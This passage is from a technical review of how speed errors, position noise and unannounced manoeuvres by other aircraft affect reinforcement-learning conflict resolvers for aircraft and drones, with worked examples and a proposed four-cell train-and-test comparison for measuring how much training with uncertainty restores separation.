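Suppose a simulator instead draws a new, independent speed error every 5 seconds, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 knots. An error of one standard deviation displaces the aircraft by 10 × 5/3600 = 0.0139 NM in 5 seconds. Over 8 minutes, the 96 errors partly cancel out. Their variances add, so the standard deviation of the total displacement is 0.0139 × √96, or about 0.14 NM. This is roughly a tenth of the displacement from the constant error.

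In general, if each speed error has a standard deviation σ and lasts for a time Δ, the displacement after a time T has a standard deviation of σ√(TΔ). For a 10-knot error over 8 minutes, this gives:

| How often the simulator draws a new speed error | Draws in 8 minutes | Standard deviation of displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5 seconds | 96 | 0.14 NM |
| Every 30 seconds | 16 | 0.33 NM |
| Every 2 minutes | 4 | 0.67 NM |
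| Once per encounter | 1 | 1.33 NM |

A description such as "10 knots of speed noise" therefore means little unless it includes how long each error lasts. If the simulator redrew the errors every 5 seconds, it would need a standard deviation of 98 knots to produce the same 1.33 NM, and no airliner in cruise would show errors that large.

The usual causes of speed error last for minutes. A wrong wind forecast or an unexpected speed setting affects the aircraft until it reaches different air or the crew changes the setting. Redrawing the error at every simulation step is easy to program, but the errors then mostly cancel out before the aircraft meet. A network trained this way can perform well without ever being exposed to a large position error.

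Redrawn position noise does not accumulate at all if it affects only the observation, as in the experiment of Badea and colleagues.

### How much a later correction can recover

A one-shot resolver decides the whole manoeuvre at once, for example a turn, a leg on the new heading and a turn back. A controller can check the manoeuvre before the aircraft flies it, and an autopilot can follow it as a list of waypoints. But the resolver cannot change the plan afterwards, so every error that arises between the decision and the closest point of approach affects the result.

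Two aircraft are flying at 450 knots on tracks that cross at right angles, and the resolver has planned for them to pass 5.5 NM apart in 8 minutes. The intruder then flies 10 knots slower than predicted, which in this geometry brings the aircraft closer together. After 8 minutes the along-track error is 1.33 NM, which reduces the miss distance by 0.94 NM, to 4.6 NM. If the resolver is one-shot, the aircraft lose separation.

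A step-by-step resolver can do better, depending on what it observes. If it receives the intruder's measured ground speed, a straight-line prediction shows the future separation of 4.6 NM almost at once. Correcting the 0.44 NM shortfall over 8 minutes takes a velocity change of 3.3 knots perpendicular to the relative velocity, but with one minute left it takes 26 knots.

If the resolver instead combines the observed position with the planned speed, it accounts only for the error that has already accumulated. After four minutes, its predicted miss distance is still slightly above 5 NM, so it detects no conflict. When it does detect one, it corrects too little because it still predicts the intruder's motion from the planned speed.

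Persistent errors are thus the most harmful for a one-shot resolver but the easiest for a step-by-step resolver to anticipate, because an intruder that has been slow for a minute will probably stay slow for the next. A speed error that changes every 5 seconds cannot be anticipated this way, but it does much less damage.

Aircraft need time to turn, so a correction can come too late. At the start of a turn, the sideways displacement from the old course is about ½at², where a is the sideways acceleration. At 450 knots and a bank angle of 25 degrees, an aircraft moves sideways by about 0.1 NM in the first 10 seconds, 0.5 NM in 20 seconds and 4 NM in a minute. These figures ignore the time needed to roll into the turn, and only part of the displacement adds to the miss distance. Halving the remaining time cuts the possible correction to about a quarter, so an error of 1 NM that is harmless with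 two minutes left may be impossible to correct with 20 seconds left.

This limit does not appear in simulators where aircraft turn instantly. An aircraft that instantly changes heading by 22.5 degrees moves almost 1 NM sideways in the next 20 seconds. An aircraft that banks at 25 degrees takes the full 20 seconds to complete the same turn and moves half as far sideways.

A resolver can also correct only for the traffic it observes. In *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025), the agent observes its own state and the three nearest aircraft at every time step, then adjusts its heading, speed or flight level. If the fourth-nearest aircraft is deviating from its predicted path, the agent cannot respond until that aircraft becomes one of the nearest three.

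According to Sui and colleagues, controllers and pilots prefer to resolve a conflict with one or two instructions. A resolver that issues a new heading every few seconds would therefore suit automated aircraft better than aircraft whose pilots receive instructions by voice.

### A one-shot resolver for two aircraft

In *Reinforcement learning for two-aircraft conflict resolution in the presence of uncertainty* (2019), Pham, Tran and colleagues studied one-shot resolvers whose manoeuvres the aircraft does not carry out exactly. They trained a separate agent for each level of noise, including none, and the success rate was about 87 per cent at every level. Sui and colleagues give the same figure in their review of earlier work.

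These results do not rule out an effect of noise. Each agent had trained with the same noise it later faced in testing, as in the experiment of Badea and colleagues, so nobody tested the agent trained without noise on inaccurate manoeuvres. That agent still failed in about 13 per cent of conflicts, so something other than noise must have limited its performance, and this could mask a moderate effect of noise.

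### A one-shot resolver in dense traffic

The group's next resolver had to avoid surrounding traffic as well as the intruder. In *A Machine Learning Approach for Conflict Resolution in Dense Traffic Scenarios* (2019), Pham, Tran and colleagues simulated 2 to 15 aircraft, all flying at 400 knots, in a circle of 50 NM radius. The required separation was 5 NM. Each scenario began with the ownship in conflict with one intruder, 4 to 8 minutes before their closest point of approach.

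In the resolver's manoeuvre, the ownship leaves its course at a point M, flies to a return point N and then heads for its original exit point. To choose M and N, the program tries times for the first turn at 30-second intervals. For each time, a neural network moves N across the map in up to 10 steps of at most 5 NM. A second network estimates the reward for each resulting manoeuvre, and the program selects the one with the highest estimate. The program finishes this search before the aircraft turns, so the resolver is one-shot even though its network acts several times.

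The simulator adds the error once the search is over. It shifts both turning points at random and calculates the reward for the shifted manoeuvre. The first turning point moves along the original course, so that the aircraft turns early or late:

a′ = a + N(0, σ·a)

Here a is the planned distance to the first turn, a′ is the actual distance, and N(0, σ·a) is a normally distributed error with mean zero. The uncertainty level σ is 0, 2, 5 or 10 per cent. The coordinates of the return point receive a similar error, based on the planned distance b of the manoeuvre instead of a. The agent receives σ as an input.

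Pham and colleagues call σ·a the variance of the error. This is odd, because a variance should be in square miles and σ·a is in miles. If the quantity really is a variance and the program works in nautical miles, the standard deviation is the square root of σ·a. If they meant the standard deviation, it is σ·a itself. The two readings give these standard deviations:

| Uncertainty level | Reading of σ·a | After 5 NM | After 20 NM | After 40 NM |
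|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | variance | 0.32 NM | 0.63 NM | 0.89 NM |
| 2% | standard deviation | 0.10 NM | 0.40 NM | 0.80 NM |
| 5% | variance | 0.50 NM | 1.00 NM | 1.41 NM |
| 5% | standard deviation | 0.25 NM | 1.00 NM | 2.00 NM |
| 10% | variance | 0.71 NM | 1.41 NM | 2.00 NM |
| 10% | standard deviation | 0.50 NM | 2.00 NM | 4.00 NM |

The readings also differ in how the error grows. If σ·a is a standard deviation, the error grows in proportion to distance, as if the aircraft had a constant speed error. If it is a variance, the error grows with the square root of distance, as it does when a simulator redraws the speed error at every step. The variance reading also depends on the unit of length. At the 10 per cent level, the error after 20 NM would be about 1.4 NM if the program worked in nautical miles, but about 1.0 NM if it worked in kilometres. Anyone repeating the experiment would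 have to check the original code to reproduce the noise.

On either reading, the highest level is severe. An aircraft flying at 400 knots covers 20 NM in 3 minutes, so an error of 1.4 to 2 NM corresponds to a constant speed error of 28 to 40 knots. The 2 per cent level corresponds to 8 to 13 knots, which is closer to the typical wind forecast error of about 10 knots that Cole and colleagues measured in the 1990s.

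As the uncertainty level rose from 0 to 10 per cent, the success rate fell from about 99 to about 91 per cent with 2 aircraft and from about 98 to about 81 per cent with 15. The gap between the two cases therefore grew from about 1 to about 10 percentage points.

Pham and colleagues explain this with maps of the return points that lead to an acceptable manoeuvre. With little traffic, these points form large connected areas. Each additional aircraft breaks the areas into smaller pieces, so a random shift is more likely to push the return point out of an acceptable area. The explanation fits the results and suggests that an agent should prefer the middle of a large area to the best point near an edge.

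The reward only indirectly encourages an agent to leave a margin. Any manoeuvre that keeps all aircraft at least 5 NM away earns between 0 and 100 points, depending on how close both turning points are to the location of the original conflict. Extra distance adds no points. An agent learns to leave a margin only because the simulator shifts the turning points before calculating the reward, which makes narrow manoeuvres sometimes fail.

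The reward favours a first turn close to the conflict, which may be 27 to 53 NM away at the start. In the noise model, however, the error grows with the distance to that turn, so an early turn would be more accurate.

A manoeuvre counted as successful only if it resolved the conflict and earned more than 40 points, so a safe but long detour could count as a failure. The 19 per cent failure rate with 15 aircraft and the highest noise includes both such detours and losses of separation, and the number of each cannot be worked out from the success rate alone.

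Noise also made the scores more variable. With 2 aircraft, their variance was about 2.8 times as high at the 2 per cent level as without noise, and about 5 times as high at the 10 per cent level. Much of the increase came with the smallest amount of noise. Training took longer at the two higher noise levels, where performance levelled off after about 2,000 iterations, compared with about 1,500 at the lower levels.

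### Why an exact intruder makes the task easier

The intruder's path never changed in either of the 2019 studies. All the uncertainty came from the ownship's own manoeuvre.

For a single pair of aircraft, only their relative position counts, but it still matters which one is out of place because the agent can influence the ownship's error. In the dense-traffic study, it can reduce the noise by turning sooner or flying a shorter detour. It has no such influence over an intruder that flies 10 knots slower than predicted.

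The difference is greater in dense traffic. An error in the ownship's position shifts it relative to all the other aircraft by the same amount and in the same direction. If the other 14 aircraft had separate speed errors, a manoeuvre would have to leave room for each error. Errors of a similar size in the surrounding traffic could therefore cause a larger drop than the one from 98 to 81 per cent, but it would take an experiment to find out how much larger.

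Pham, Tran and colleagues returned to the problem in 2022 with *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Path Stretch Vector Resolution in Dense Traffic*. A path stretch is a detour that leaves the route and later rejoins it. The resolver again decided in two stages and outperformed two baseline algorithms. In dense traffic, its success rate was at least 95 per cent under low uncertainty and at least 87 per cent under medium uncertainty.

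The 2022 work identifies uncertainty as the most important factor in the agent's performance. This agrees with the group's 2019 results for dense traffic, where noise reduced success much more than adding aircraft alone did. The 2022 work also describes high traffic density combined with high uncertainty as a challenge for any learning model. The group's lowest success rate in 2019 occurred under those conditions.

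### A priority-ranking resolver with a limited position error

Sui and colleagues' resolver handles conflicts between several aircraft one command at a time. It calculates an urgency for each conflict, equal to 1 divided by the time until the loss of separation. It then adds up the urgencies for each aircraft and starts with the aircraft that has the highest total.

A neural network then proposes a change of altitude, speed or heading for that aircraft, and can delay the change in units of 20 seconds. If the program predicts that the command will leave one of the aircraft's conflicts unresolved or create a new one, it withdraws the command and moves the aircraft to the end of the queue. Otherwise, the aircraft carries out the command, and the program recalculates the order for the remaining aircraft. This ranking gave clearly better results than a random order.

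The program accounts for position error when it detects conflicts. It calculates an ellipse around each predicted position from the along-track and cross-track standard deviations, then replaces the ellipse with a circle whose radius is the ellipse's long axis. This is a conservative choice because the circle allows for as much error across the track as along it. A conflict exists if the horizontal distance between two circles is 10 km or less and the vertical distance is 300 metres or less.

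But Sui and colleagues limit the radius to 1 NM. They justify this with RNAV 1, a navigation standard that requires an aircraft to stay within 1 NM of its route for at least 95 per cent of the flight time. RNAV 1 concerns how accurately an aircraft follows its route, whereas the along-track error depends on how accurate the speed prediction is. With a growth rate of 0.25 NM per minute, one standard deviation of along-track error passes 1 NM after 4 minutes, even if it starts at zero. The network receives predictions up to 12 minutes ahead, so for most of that period the limit removes the growth that the equation for σ_AT describes.

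As described, the error also acts as a safety margin rather than a disturbance. Two circles with the maximum radius increase the required distance between predicted positions from 10 to 13.7 km (about 7.4 NM). The description does not mention the simulator randomly moving aircraft away from their predicted positions. A network trained this way learns to keep aircraft further apart, but it does not practise recovering from wrong predictions.

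The simulated traffic followed real flight plans from June 2018 around the busiest route point in China. With 20 to 30 aircraft in the airspace, the resolver succeeded in 94 per cent of the 6,000 training scenarios and 85 per cent of 1,000 new ones. A scenario counted as a success if the aircraft involved had no conflict with one another or with surrounding traffic until 270 seconds after the time of the first predicted conflict. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that safe operation would require a 100 per cent success rate.

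The paper reports no run without the position error, so its results don't show whether that error made the task harder. The gap of 9 percentage points between the training and test scenarios measures how well the resolver handles situations it has not seen before.

The network mostly chose altitude changes. Sui and colleagues attribute this to how quickly and effectively such changes resolve a conflict. The error model may also have contributed, because it covers only horizontal position, and horizontal errors no longer matter once two aircraft are more than 300 metres apart vertically. The model includes no uncertainty about how fast an aircraft climbs or descends, although in real operations vertical error is largest during these manoeuvres.

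Sui and colleagues report that Sui, Ma and Wei (2023) also accounted for trajectory uncertainty in conflicts between two aircraft in three dimensions. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) did so for several aircraft, each with its own learning agent, but only in two dimensions.

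## Unknown intent and unannounced manoeuvres

Wind and speed errors change an aircraft's velocity by a few knots, or a few tens of knots at worst, while a turn can change it by hundreds. Aircraft turn for ordinary reasons, such as a bend in the route, a storm cloud or an instruction from a controller. A turn is an *unannounced manoeuvre* if the resolver had no information about it beforehand, even if it was lawful and well planned.

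In *The Effects of Limited Intent Information Availability on Self-Separation in Mixed Operations*, a 2012 NASA study, Lewis, Phojanamongkolkij and Wing point out that aircraft do not have to share their intent. The US rule for ADS-B, the system through which aircraft broadcast their position, requires them to transmit their current position and velocity but not their upcoming turns.

### Four cases of intent

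| Case | What the intruder does | What the resolver can know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Shared intent | publishes its route and follows it | the whole path, apart from errors in timing |
| Hidden intent | follows a fixed route that the resolver does not have | nothing about a turn until it begins |
| Changing intent | alters its plan during the encounter, for example to avoid a storm | at best, a prompt update |
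| Reaction to the ownship | changes course because of what the ownship does | only what it can predict about the intruder's response |

Some planners require shared intent. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) assumes that timed future positions are available for every intruder, and enlarges the required separation to cover position errors. It describes this assumption as reasonable where aircraft exchange planned trajectories or submit them to a common coordination service.

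Hidden intent is a communication problem, since someone knows the intruder's route and could transmit it. Changing intent is harder to handle, because at the start of the encounter even the intruder's pilot doesn't know about the later turn. When the intruder reacts to the ownship, the ownship partly causes the manoeuvre it has to predict, so a forecast that considers only the intruder cannot be complete.

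An aircraft can move from one case to another within a minute. If it leaves its published route to avoid another aircraft, the published route is wrong from then on. Shared intent is therefore least reliable in dense traffic, where aircraft manoeuvre most often.

### Missed conflicts and false conflicts

State-based prediction does not account for a turn until the aircraft's velocity changes. Intent-based prediction splits the time ahead at every planned turn and applies the CPA formulas to each straight leg. A predicted loss of separation counts only if it occurs before either aircraft leaves that leg.

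*The Effect of Intent on Conflict Detection and Resolution* (Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2020) describes two errors that result from ignoring turns. A *missed conflict* is a loss of separation that isn't predicted because it results from a turn. A *false conflict* is a predicted loss that a turn will prevent. Ignoring the ownship's turns also causes both errors, even though the resolver always has access to the ownship's plan.

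Ribeiro and colleagues measured how common these errors are by simulating delivery drones in BlueSky. Each drone flew 15 to 20 NM and changed to a random new heading five times. The required separation was 200 metres and the look-ahead time was five minutes. At any moment, state-based prediction found only about 10 per cent of the existing conflicts. It produced hardly any false ones, which they attribute to the short look-ahead.

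*Intent-Based CD&R*, which simulated drones above a rectangular street grid, did find a much lower false-positive rate for its intent-based method than for the state-based method at every traffic density. The intent-based method calculated each drone's position at 3-second intervals along its route. A likely reason for the difference is that drones above streets turn more often, so they are more likely to turn before the predicted loss of separation.

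The 10 per cent figure makes state-based prediction look worse than it is, because most missed conflicts become detectable after the turn, when there may still be time to resolve them. In the 2020 experiment, adding intent reduced losses of separation by much less than it increased the number of detected conflicts.

### A 30-degree turn from a parallel track

Two aircraft fly side by side on parallel tracks, 8 NM apart, both at 450 knots. Their relative velocity is zero, so state-based prediction keeps them 8 NM apart indefinitely. The formula for time to CPA then divides by zero, so a program that uses this time as an input has to supply a substitute value.

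The intruder then turns 30 degrees towards the ownship. If the turn is instantaneous, the relative velocity changes by

2 × 450 × sin 15° ≈ 233 knots

The intruder now closes on the ownship's track at 225 knots and falls back at 60 knots, because it makes less progress along the original direction. After t hours the separation is √((8 − 225t)² + (60t)²) NM, which falls to 5 NM after about 49 seconds. A resolver that acts every 5 seconds can make about ten decisions in that time. If neither aircraft manoeuvres further, they pass 2.1 NM apart after two minutes.

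The next table compares this turn with smaller changes in relative velocity. In the first three rows, the whole change points towards the other aircraft.

| Change | Size in knots | Time until separation falls to 5 NM |
|---|---|---|
| Typical wind forecast error in the 1990s | 10 | 18 minutes |
| Large wind forecast error | 20 | 9 minutes |
| Extreme wind forecast error | 60 | 3 minutes |
| 5-degree turn | 39 | 4 minutes 36 seconds |
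| 10-degree turn | 78 | 2 minutes 19 seconds |
| 30-degree turn | 233 | 49 seconds |

In practice the wind would matter even less, because on parallel tracks shared wind cancels out and a speed error only puts one aircraft ahead of the other. A modest safety margin can also cover a 10-knot error, but no practical margin covers a 30-degree turn.

The same example in reverse gives a false conflict. If the intruder is already on the converging track but its route turns parallel to the ownship's when the two aircraft are 8 NM apart, state-based prediction predicts a loss of separation that will not occur. A resolver that acts on this prediction makes an unnecessary turn, which other aircraft then have to deal with.

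### Inferring intent from the start of a turn

A resolver without the flight plan can still infer what the intruder is about to do by observing its motion. The parallel-track example shows how long this takes.

At 450 knots and a bank angle of 25 degrees, an airliner's heading changes by about 1.1 degrees per second, so a 30-degree turn takes about 27 seconds. Separation then falls to 5 NM after 62 seconds instead of 49. During the turn, state-based prediction extends whatever velocity the intruder has at that moment:

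| Time since the turn began | Heading change so far | Predicted time to loss of separation | Actual time to loss of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 6° | 241 seconds | 57 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 11° | 118 seconds | 52 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 17° | 75 seconds | 47 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 23° | 53 seconds | 42 seconds |
| 27 seconds | 30° | 35 seconds | 35 seconds |

With a five-minute look-ahead, the conflict appears within about 4 seconds, but the prediction puts it four minutes away when less than one minute remains. A resolver that has learned to wait when a conflict is four minutes away will therefore wait when it should act.

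Sensor noise adds to the delay. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (Bahari Kordabad, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) simulates velocity errors with a standard deviation of about 4 metres per second. For an aircraft flying at 450 knots, an error of that size across its track changes the measured heading by about 1 degree. A resolver that ignores heading changes below three standard deviations would need about 3 seconds to recognise the turn.

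Knowing the rate of turn helps more than a better measurement of velocity. If the resolver assumes that the intruder will keep turning at the same rate, it predicts a loss 53 seconds after the start of the turn, which is 9 seconds too early but errs on the safe side. The same assumption would raise a false alarm for an intruder that levels its wings after 3 degrees. The first few seconds of a turn don't show where it will end, and waiting to find out takes the whole 27 seconds.

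Many learned resolvers do not receive other aircraft's rate of turn. The 2022 resolver by Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, has no input for how its neighbours' headings are changing. In a single observation, an intruder flying steadily on a converging course looks the same as one halfway through a turn. A network with memory could distinguish them by comparing two successive observations. The drone policy in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) is recurrent, so it carries information from one step to the next. Its simulator randomly perturbs the intruders' headings so that the policy cannot predict the rest of an encounter from a fixed model of their paths.

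The ownship's delay uses up part of the same time. Suppose the ownship makes the same 30-degree turn in the same direction, which puts the aircraft back on parallel tracks. To end up at least 5 NM apart, it must start turning within 49 seconds of the intruder. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues allow 1 second for an automatic response and 12 seconds for a remote pilot, who may have to talk to a controller first. If recognising the intruder's turn takes 5 seconds and the remote pilot takes 12 to respond, 32 of the 49 seconds remain.

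### Conventions that come from a shared policy

When every aircraft in training uses the same network, neighbours become easier to predict. Two aircraft that meet exactly head-on receive the same inputs, each from its own point of view, so a deterministic network gives both the same command. They move apart whether both turn right or both turn left. Either convention works as long as every aircraft follows it, so training can settle on one without any exchange of messages. For example, the resolver that Badea, Groot and colleagues trained in 2022 had a counterclockwise preference.

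An aircraft that follows its own plan need not obey the convention. At 450 knots, a 10-degree turn gives an aircraft a sideways speed of 78 knots. If the ownship turns 10 degrees to its right in a head-on encounter, the outcome depends on the intruder:

| Intruder's action | Sideways speed at which they separate | Time to move 5 NM apart sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Turns 10° to its right | 156 knots | 1 minute 55 seconds |
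| Continues straight ahead | 78 knots | 3 minutes 50 seconds |
| Turns 10° to its left | 0 | never |

A network trained only against copies of itself may learn to start its turn two minutes before the encounter, because that was always enough in training. If the intruder flies straight, the network needs to start nearly two minutes earlier. If the intruder turns left, perhaps only to follow its route, it completely cancels the effect of the network's turn.

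A mathematical version of this dependence appears in Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Deadlocks Is Not Enough*. They use a safety filter, a program that changes an aircraft's course as little as possible while keeping it safe. Let p₁ and p₂ be the positions of two aircraft, u₁ and u₂ their velocities, and h = |p₁ − p₂|² − r², where r is the safe distance. The aircraft stay safe if

αh + 2(p₁ − p₂)·(u₁ − u₂) ≥ 0

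The second term is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant, so the condition slows the approach as h gets close to zero. Because it contains both velocities, neither aircraft can check it alone. Qi and colleagues split it into two halves, one for each aircraft:

(α/2)h + 2(p₁ − p₂)·u₁ ≥ 0

(α/2)h + 2(p₂ − p₁)·u₂ ≥ 0

The two halves add up to the original condition. If the second aircraft does not run the filter, the first can satisfy its own half and still lose separation. A learned policy has no explicit split like this, but training with copies of itself could teach it to do only its share.

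Identical rules can also fail without a suitable convention. Qi and colleagues analyse encounters in which two aircraft with crossing routes make mirror-image corrections. Each turns just enough to avoid the other, so they fly side by side for a long time and neither can cross to its destination. This happened with their safety filter and with two other common types of avoidance controller. To resolve it, they have each aircraft estimate the other's intention from its behaviour, without communication, and use that estimate to decide which of them has priority.

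A learned policy might avoid this problem, since it can learn to treat traffic on the left differently from traffic on the right. But even when all aircraft share one policy, the ownship may not be able to anticipate every turn. Ribeiro (2023), in *Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, describes knock-on effects in dense traffic, where intruders that avoid one another change course unexpectedly and make the ownship's manoeuvre less effective. If the ownship observes only its four nearest neighbours, one of them may turn to avoid an aircraft that the ownship does not observe. Ribeiro lists tests with greater uncertainty about intruders' positions among the steps needed before these methods can be used.

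Robustness tests often keep every aircraft on the same policy. In *Self-organized arrival system for urban air mobility*, Waltz, Okhrin and Schultz (2024) trained one policy to guide air taxis to a landing site, with each aircraft acting on local information. They tested it with sensor noise and with a different pattern of arriving traffic, but not with an aircraft that followed a different policy.

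### Experiments with unpredictable intruders

*Reinforcement Learning for UAV Adaptive Conflict Detection and Resolution with VFR-dominated Aircraft* (2026), a conference paper from TU Dresden, trains a drone to avoid crewed aircraft that do not share its learned policy. These aircraft fly under visual flight rules (VFR), where pilots navigate and keep clear of others mainly by looking outside. The pilots can change course without telling anyone electronically, so their intent is hidden and can change. In the simulator, the crewed aircraft move with some randomness.

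The training algorithm is proximal policy optimization, which limits how far each update can change the policy. The network receives positions, distances, headings, risk warnings and recent avoidance manoeuvres. The reward heavily penalises losses of separation and time spent in a risk zone. The abstract reports that the trained drone flew consistent, collision-free trajectories and responded effectively to sudden intrusions, but gives no figures for either result.

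The result is encouraging for training with unpredictable intruders, but it does not show that the randomness in training helped. Showing that would require a second drone, trained with predictable aircraft and tested against the same random ones. The drone is also described as highly agile, so it may be able to avoid an intruder that turns unexpectedly at short range where an airliner, which needs 20 seconds to move half a mile sideways, could not.

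Random behaviour is also only a rough model of a pilot. Musavi (2017), in *A Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, criticises tests of avoidance systems in which the intruder never changes its path or always follows a predefined rule. The thesis cites research on TCAS, the collision warning system in airliners, in which only 13 per cent of pilots' responses matched the model the system's developers had assumed. These were responses to emergency instructions, so the figure does not measure how often pilots depart from a flight plan.

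Musavi instead models pilots with reinforcement learning and *level-k reasoning*. A level-0 pilot ignores what others might do, a level-1 pilot chooses the best response to level-0 pilots, and a level-2 pilot chooses the best response to level-1 pilots. In the three-dimensional version, pilots can move up a level during an encounter if they detect a conflict. Intruders flown by these simulated pilots react to the ownship in different ways. Musavi used them to evaluate avoidance systems that do not learn, but a learned resolver could be tested against them too.

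### Experiments that add or remove flight-plan information

The clearest evidence on the value of knowing intent comes from resolvers that do not learn. Lewis and colleagues simulated airliners at about twice the traffic density of American high-altitude airspace at the time. Some aircraft kept themselves separated using onboard software that looked about 10 minutes ahead. The others represented conventional traffic and turned to avoid a moving storm and one another, but not the self-separating aircraft.

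The experiment varied how many future turning points the conventional aircraft broadcast and how often. The aircraft sent one point at a time, so a full update of four points at 20-second intervals took 80 seconds. The table combines the runs with two, three and four turning points.

| Time between broadcast points | Flight hours | Conflicts per flight hour | Losses of separation | Losses per 1,000 flight hours |
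|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intent broadcast | 529 | 2.12 | 21 | 40 |
| 20 seconds | 1,647 | 1.35 | 50 | 30 |
| 10 seconds | 1,649 | 1.29 | 15 | 9 |
| 3 seconds | 1,637 | 1.14 | 6 | 4 |

Lewis and colleagues warn that there were too few losses to draw statistically significant conclusions about them. If the losses were independent, however, a gap as large as 40 to 4 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The effect on the number of conflicts was significant.

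Slow updates removed most of the benefit of sharing intent. When aircraft sent four turning points at 20-second intervals, there were 29 losses of separation in 546 hours, more than without any intent. With the same four points at 3-second intervals, there were none in 562 hours. The first two turning points matter most, and aircraft repeated them less often when they sent more points. A full cycle of four points at 20-second intervals also takes 80 seconds, longer than the 62 seconds between the start of the turn and the loss of separation in the parallel-track example.

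Intent information also increased the median time between detecting a conflict and the predicted loss of separation, from 7.7 minutes to between 8 and 8.5. More usefully, it reduced the share of conflicts that appeared with less than five minutes to go, from 24 per cent to between 10 and 19 per cent. Lewis and colleagues still considered self-separation feasible without intent information, provided that the procedures and algorithms could cope with conflicts that appear at very short notice.

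In the 2020 drone experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues tested how a resolver should use intent information. They compared three versions of a geometric resolver, which chooses a velocity that would not lead to a loss of separation. The first version used only each intruder's current velocity. The second avoided both the straight-line path given by that velocity and the intruder's planned route. The third used the planned route until an aircraft began an avoiding manoeuvre, then switched to the straight-line path.

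Using the straight-line and intent-based predictions together led to fewer losses of separation than using present velocity alone, mainly when each aircraft took the smallest avoiding manoeuvre available. When aircraft instead chose the manoeuvre closest to their destination, using both predictions gave no improvement at the highest density. Alternating between the two predictions led to more losses than ignoring intent. An intruder close to a planned turn may start to avoid another aircraft and continue nearly straight ahead, and the resolver can switch to the straight-line prediction too late to prevent a loss.

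Guarding against both possibilities leaves less room to manoeuvre. With the smallest-manoeuvre rule, the share of velocities free of predicted losses of separation fell from 41 to 23 per cent as traffic increased from 86 to 148 drones. The share of calculations that produced no solution rose from 4.6 to 12.7 per cent.

Bahari Kordabad and colleagues compared an intent-aware controller with ACAS Xu, a standard avoidance system for drones that uses only current positions and velocities. Their controller received each intruder's next waypoint and calculated the shortest flyable path to it. It then planned two minutes ahead, carried out the first second of the plan and replanned. It scored better than ACAS Xu with fixed delays and perfect sensors, and also with random delays and sensor errors. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the waypoints, because the two systems also used different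 control methods. A fairer test of intent would give the same controller straight-line predictions instead of waypoints.

Badea, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024), in *The Benefits of Using Intent Information in Tactical Conflict Resolution*, found a case where intent information was hardly needed. They simulated 100 to 600 drones above the streets of central Vienna, with a required separation of 32 metres, and compared three rule-based methods. The first projected current velocities in straight lines, the second used the street map to consider every route an intruder might take, and the third was given the intended route.

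Without wind, the last two methods prevented losses of separation about equally well, and clearly better than straight-line prediction. Considering every possible route produced many false conflicts, but most disappeared before the drone had to act. At the highest density, both methods lengthened flights by about 30 seconds, or 5 per cent, compared with straight-line prediction.

This is possible because the street map limits an intruder to a few directions at each crossing. In open airspace, it can turn in any direction. To guard against every turn for two minutes at 450 knots, ignoring the time the turn takes, a resolver would have to treat aircraft up to 13 NM to the side and 35 NM ahead as conflicts.

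Badea and colleagues also ran the Vienna traffic in wind that varied from street to street and that the drones could not predict. In light wind, the two methods that used the map still performed better. In the strongest winds, straight-line prediction had the fewest losses of separation. It made a new prediction from the measured velocity at every update. The other methods relied on estimating which drone would reach a crossing first, and the wind made those estimates wrong even when the intended route was known exactly.

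## What would show that separation has been restored

A resolver trained in a simulator without uncertainty may lose separation more often when other aircraft do not fly as predicted. Restoring separation means removing those additional losses. To count them, researchers have to test that resolver in uncertain traffic, and several of the studies described so far omit that test.

### The four-cell comparison

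A complete comparison needs two resolvers that differ only in whether their training included uncertainty. Both then fly in exact and in uncertain traffic, which gives four loss rates:

| | Tested in exact traffic | Tested in uncertain traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without uncertainty | A | B |
| Trained with uncertainty | C | D |

The harm that uncertainty does to the resolver trained without it is B − A. Training with uncertainty removes B − D of this, so

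share of lost separation restored = (B − D) / (B − A)

Suppose a resolver trained in exact traffic has 0.5 losses of separation per episode there and 2.0 in unpredicted wind, while a resolver trained in that wind has 0.8 in the same wind. Training in wind then removed 1.2 of the 1.5 losses that the wind added, or 80 per cent. If the resolver trained in wind has 0.7 losses in exact traffic, it is less safe there than the first resolver. If the first resolver has about as many losses in wind as in exact traffic, there was little separation to restore and the percentage is meaningless.

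Badea and colleagues measured A, at 0.52 losses of separation per episode, and D, at 0.48 or 0.79 depending on how often position errors occurred. They did not measure B, so their figures don't show how much training with uncertainty helped. If D is taken as 0.79, that training would have achieved almost nothing if B were 0.8, but would have restored 94 per cent of the lost separation if B were 5.

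The 2019 study of two-aircraft conflicts by Pham, Tran and colleagues also covers only A and D, with a success rate of about 87 per cent in each. The dense-traffic study by Pham and colleagues seems to use one network trained on all four noise levels, since the network receives the noise level as an input and the test scenarios drew that level at random. If so, its success rate of 98 per cent with 15 aircraft and no noise belongs in C, and the 81 per cent at the highest noise level belongs in D. The study would then contain no resolver trained only on exact manoeuvres.

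A network can perform well in the conditions it was trained on and much worse in others. When Badea and colleagues doubled the traffic from 10 to 20 aircraft without retraining the network, losses of separation rose from 0.52 to 7.22 per episode. The number of aircraft pairs rose from 45 to 190, which on its own would bring the losses to about 2.2. The rest of the increase probably reflects the unfamiliar traffic and the network's observation of only the two nearest aircraft.

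For the networks with altitude control, which were trained at the same density they were tested at, the rise was only from 0.88 to 1.48. Judging by those two results alone, density would seem to matter little. Wind could have a similar hidden effect on a network trained in calm air.

Some studies compare B with D. Vlaskin and colleagues found only a minor difference in losses between resolvers trained with and without position noise. Either the noise did little harm or training with it did not help, and comparing B with A would show which.

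*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* reports that a policy trained against corrupted positions outperformed one trained without them. It also proves that, under its training method, the gap in safety performance between clean and corrupted observations grows at most in proportion to the probability of corruption. This bound limits the difference between C and D, but it does not show how much corruption harms a policy trained without it.

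### Losses, solved conflicts, severity and detours

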